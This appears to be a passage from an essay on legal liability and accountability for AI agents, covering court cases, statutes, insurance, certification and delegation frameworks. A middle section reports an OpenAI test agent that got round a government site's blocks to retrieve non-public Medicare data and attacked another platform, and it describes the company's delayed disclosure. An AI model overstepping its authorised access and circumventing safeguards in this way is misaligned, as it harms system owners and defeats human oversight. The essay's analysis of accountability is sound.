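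The tribunal thought this a remarkable argument. It held in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is hard to see why a company should escape liability for a false statement to a customer because software wrote it.

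California has put a similar principle into a statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create automatic liability. The person suing still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that others share the fault, or that the harm was unforeseeable. A vendor may therefore still raise Matthias's point about foresight by arguing that nobody could have expected the agent to do what it did.

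Employers have answered for their employees' decisions for centuries. If a delivery driver on his round negligently hits a cyclist, his employer normally has to pay, however carefully it chose and trained him. The employer profits from the work, can supervise it, and usually has more money than the driver. But the employer's liability depends on what the employee was doing. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable to its staff after an employee published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 of them, because he was pursuing a vendetta and not doing his job.

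An AI agent has no vendettas, so liability for its actions is in one respect easier to settle than liability for an employee's. But an employer's liability normally depends on the employee having done something wrong, such as driving negligently. That rule is harder to apply to software, which can't be negligent or have a guilty intention. If liability depended only on intention, a firm could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with software.

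Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a way round this in "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024). They treat AI programs as agents that work for people and create risks but have no intentions. They argue that responsibility lies with the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs, and that courts should judge them by objective standards. A court could ask whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk, or treat them as if they had intended the likely consequences. A firm would then owe its customers no less care when it used an AI agent in place of a person. If a competent human reviewer would have caught the liability clause, the firm couldn't excuse the mistake by saying that no human had checked.

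The proposal doesn't settle whether the manager's firm or the vendor takes the employer's place. The firm writes the instructions and decides how much to check, while the vendor trains the model and can change it overnight. Their contract will usually settle this between them, and software vendors commonly cap their liability at the previous year's fees. If the firm pays £500 a month, it could recover at most £6,000 of its £1 million loss under such a cap. The vendor then has as little incentive to prevent failures as the reviewer who is leaving next week.

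The European Union's new product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker also remains liable for defects that arise after sale from updates under its control. Member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

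The contract manager gets almost nothing from this. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or loss of data, not for property or data used purely for work. The directive doesn't cover a firm that lost money on a bad contract or a supplier that lost a customer. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to help people bring fault-based claims for harm from AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

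### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to part of an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research public spending on medicines and medical care. When the site blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent got round the restrictions and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, puts the intrusion in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

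The Australian government didn't notice the Medicare incident, and OpenAI found it only when it searched its records for similar behaviour after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had written up the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't tell anyone in Australia until 10 September. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox where the public can send security tips to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there found the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

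The public learned of the breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who announced it in New York on 23 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He had already complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor" and said that the agent's contacts with three other websites appeared entirely normal. But the documents released in November show that the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

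OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In October, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies acknowledged they could currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

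By the start of December, OpenAI had faced only mild consequences, namely some damage to its reputation and the prospect of stricter rules. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law (Boston 25 News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*). The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a HeadTopics news summary written partly by AI. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. It plans a regulator that can fine AI companies, under legislation due in 2027.

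Matthias's gap is hard to find in this story. OpenAI chose to run an agent with fewer safeguards than usual and give it internet access, then failed for weeks to notice what it had done. People made those decisions and can explain them, whether or not anyone could have predicted this particular intrusion. In Bovens's terms, the company eventually gave an account, answered questions and heard a harsh judgement. But it did so when it chose to, and the government had no settled way to impose a penalty. Perhaps a heavy penalty would have been out of proportion for aggregate statistics that have since become public. The twelve weeks of silence are harder to excuse, and nobody has been penalised for them either.

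Computer crimes usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says that its models took actions the company did not intend. The review suggests considering a new offence, close to what Ayres and Balkin proposed. It would apply to a company that develops an AI model that causes harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". So far the government has agreed only to consider the offence. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

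Punishing incidents can also make companies hide them. Suppose a company expects the government to discover one in ten of the incidents it conceals. If reporting an incident brings a £1 million fine, concealing it is cheaper unless the fine for a concealed incident is above £10 million. Since no Australian system had detected the Medicare intrusion, the real chance of discovery may be well under one in ten. This is a good reason for another recommendation, that the government explore legal protection for companies that report promptly.

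### What a firm can put in the tool's place

A firm that wants to use an agent before the law is settled can borrow rules from professions that have long supervised assistants. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers who use generative AI remain responsible for the work, and that how thoroughly they must check it depends on the tool and the task. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by the citations when questioned. They couldn't blame the software because they had a duty to check what they filed.

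Most people who use agents have no professional licence to lose, but their employer can give somebody a comparable duty. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, which is Australian government guidance, advises organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks of their own use of AI. An executive is a better choice than the final reviewer because she can change the budget, the vendor or the number of reviews per day. But even a strict duty can't make her or the lawyer catch mistakes that a person is unable to see.

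Insurance pays the victim even when nobody was at fault, but it can also make vendors careless. Suppose a vendor's agent reviews 10,000 contracts a year and misses 50 dangerous clauses, each costing a customer £20,000. Better testing would cost £300,000 and reduce the misses to 30, saving customers £400,000. A vendor that had to pay for the harm would do the testing. If an insurer pays instead and charges the same premium either way, the vendor saves £300,000 by skipping the testing. To restore the incentive, the insurer must be able to tell careful vendors from careless ones and charge them less, but it has little past data to go on. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from certain policies. A supplier whom the agent dropped would also still lack an explanation, even if insurance paid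 him.

Certification could give insurers and buyers some of the missing information. The manager can't inspect a model, but an independent body could test it and publish the results. Certificates vary widely in what they cover. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, shows that an organisation has a proper system for managing AI. That is useful to know about a vendor, but it doesn't measure how many renewal clauses the vendor's agent misses. A certificate for the agent's performance would be more informative for the manager, but only until the next update. The certifier also needs something to lose if it passes a bad product, particularly when the vendor is paying for the test.

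The firm needs to know who authorised what before it can hold anyone to account for a failure. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the protocols that let people log in to one website through another. An agent would carry credentials that identify it, identify the person it acts for and list what that person has allowed. The manager could write "read supplier contracts, but don't send anything outside the firm", and software would turn this into access rules that an auditor can inspect. A supplier who received an odd message from the agent could check whether the firm had authorised it.

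Such a record would have settled the argument among the three translation vendors about who was acting for whom, but it would have shown whose translation was wrong only if somebody had also kept the text at each stage. An agent with permission to read contracts may still read them badly. Someone also has to read the records. OpenAI evidently had enough records to reconstruct the Medicare intrusion, but it looked at them only after a bigger incident gave it a reason to.

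Tomašev and colleagues combine several of these measures in their framework for delegation among people and AI agents. It has five requirements: continual assessment of the delegate, the ability to change plans midway, transparent records, markets that can match tasks to delegates on a large scale, and protection against failures that spread. A delegator would first divide the task until someone could verify the outcome of every part. Agents or people would then bid for the parts and show certificates of their skills. A contract would specify how to check the result, how often the delegate reports and how much freedom it has. It would also set automatic penalties for a breach and compensation for the delegate if the delegator cancels. If an agent performed badly, the delegator could replace it before the job was finished. The researchers accept that this process would not be worth the overhead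 for short, low-stakes tasks.

Under the framework, an agent should also question a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context, so that a mistake at the top of a chain doesn't pass through every agent below it.

The design has not been tested, and contract review reveals two problems with it. The manager can divide the job into sixty clauses and verify the summary of each, but may still miss a risk created by the way clause 9 changes the meaning of clause 41, because no single part of the job covers both. The automatic penalties also work only if the company that owns the agent is large enough to pay them and small enough for them to matter. The researchers themselves say that existing frameworks lack satisfactory ways to assign liability, and better records help with that only once a court or a contract has determined who pays.

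People outside the contract are easy to forget in all these schemes. Mateescu gives five conditions for legitimate delegation to AI agents: authorisation, limits on scope, oversight that people can understand, the ability to contest what the agent does, and the preservation of human skill. These conditions protect the user. The manager can interrupt her agent, revise its work and refuse its recommendations, but the supplier who loses his contract isn't a user. He never authorised the agent and can't see its records. To contest the decision, he needs a person at the firm who will listen to him, find out what happened and, if the agent was wrong, give him the contract back.
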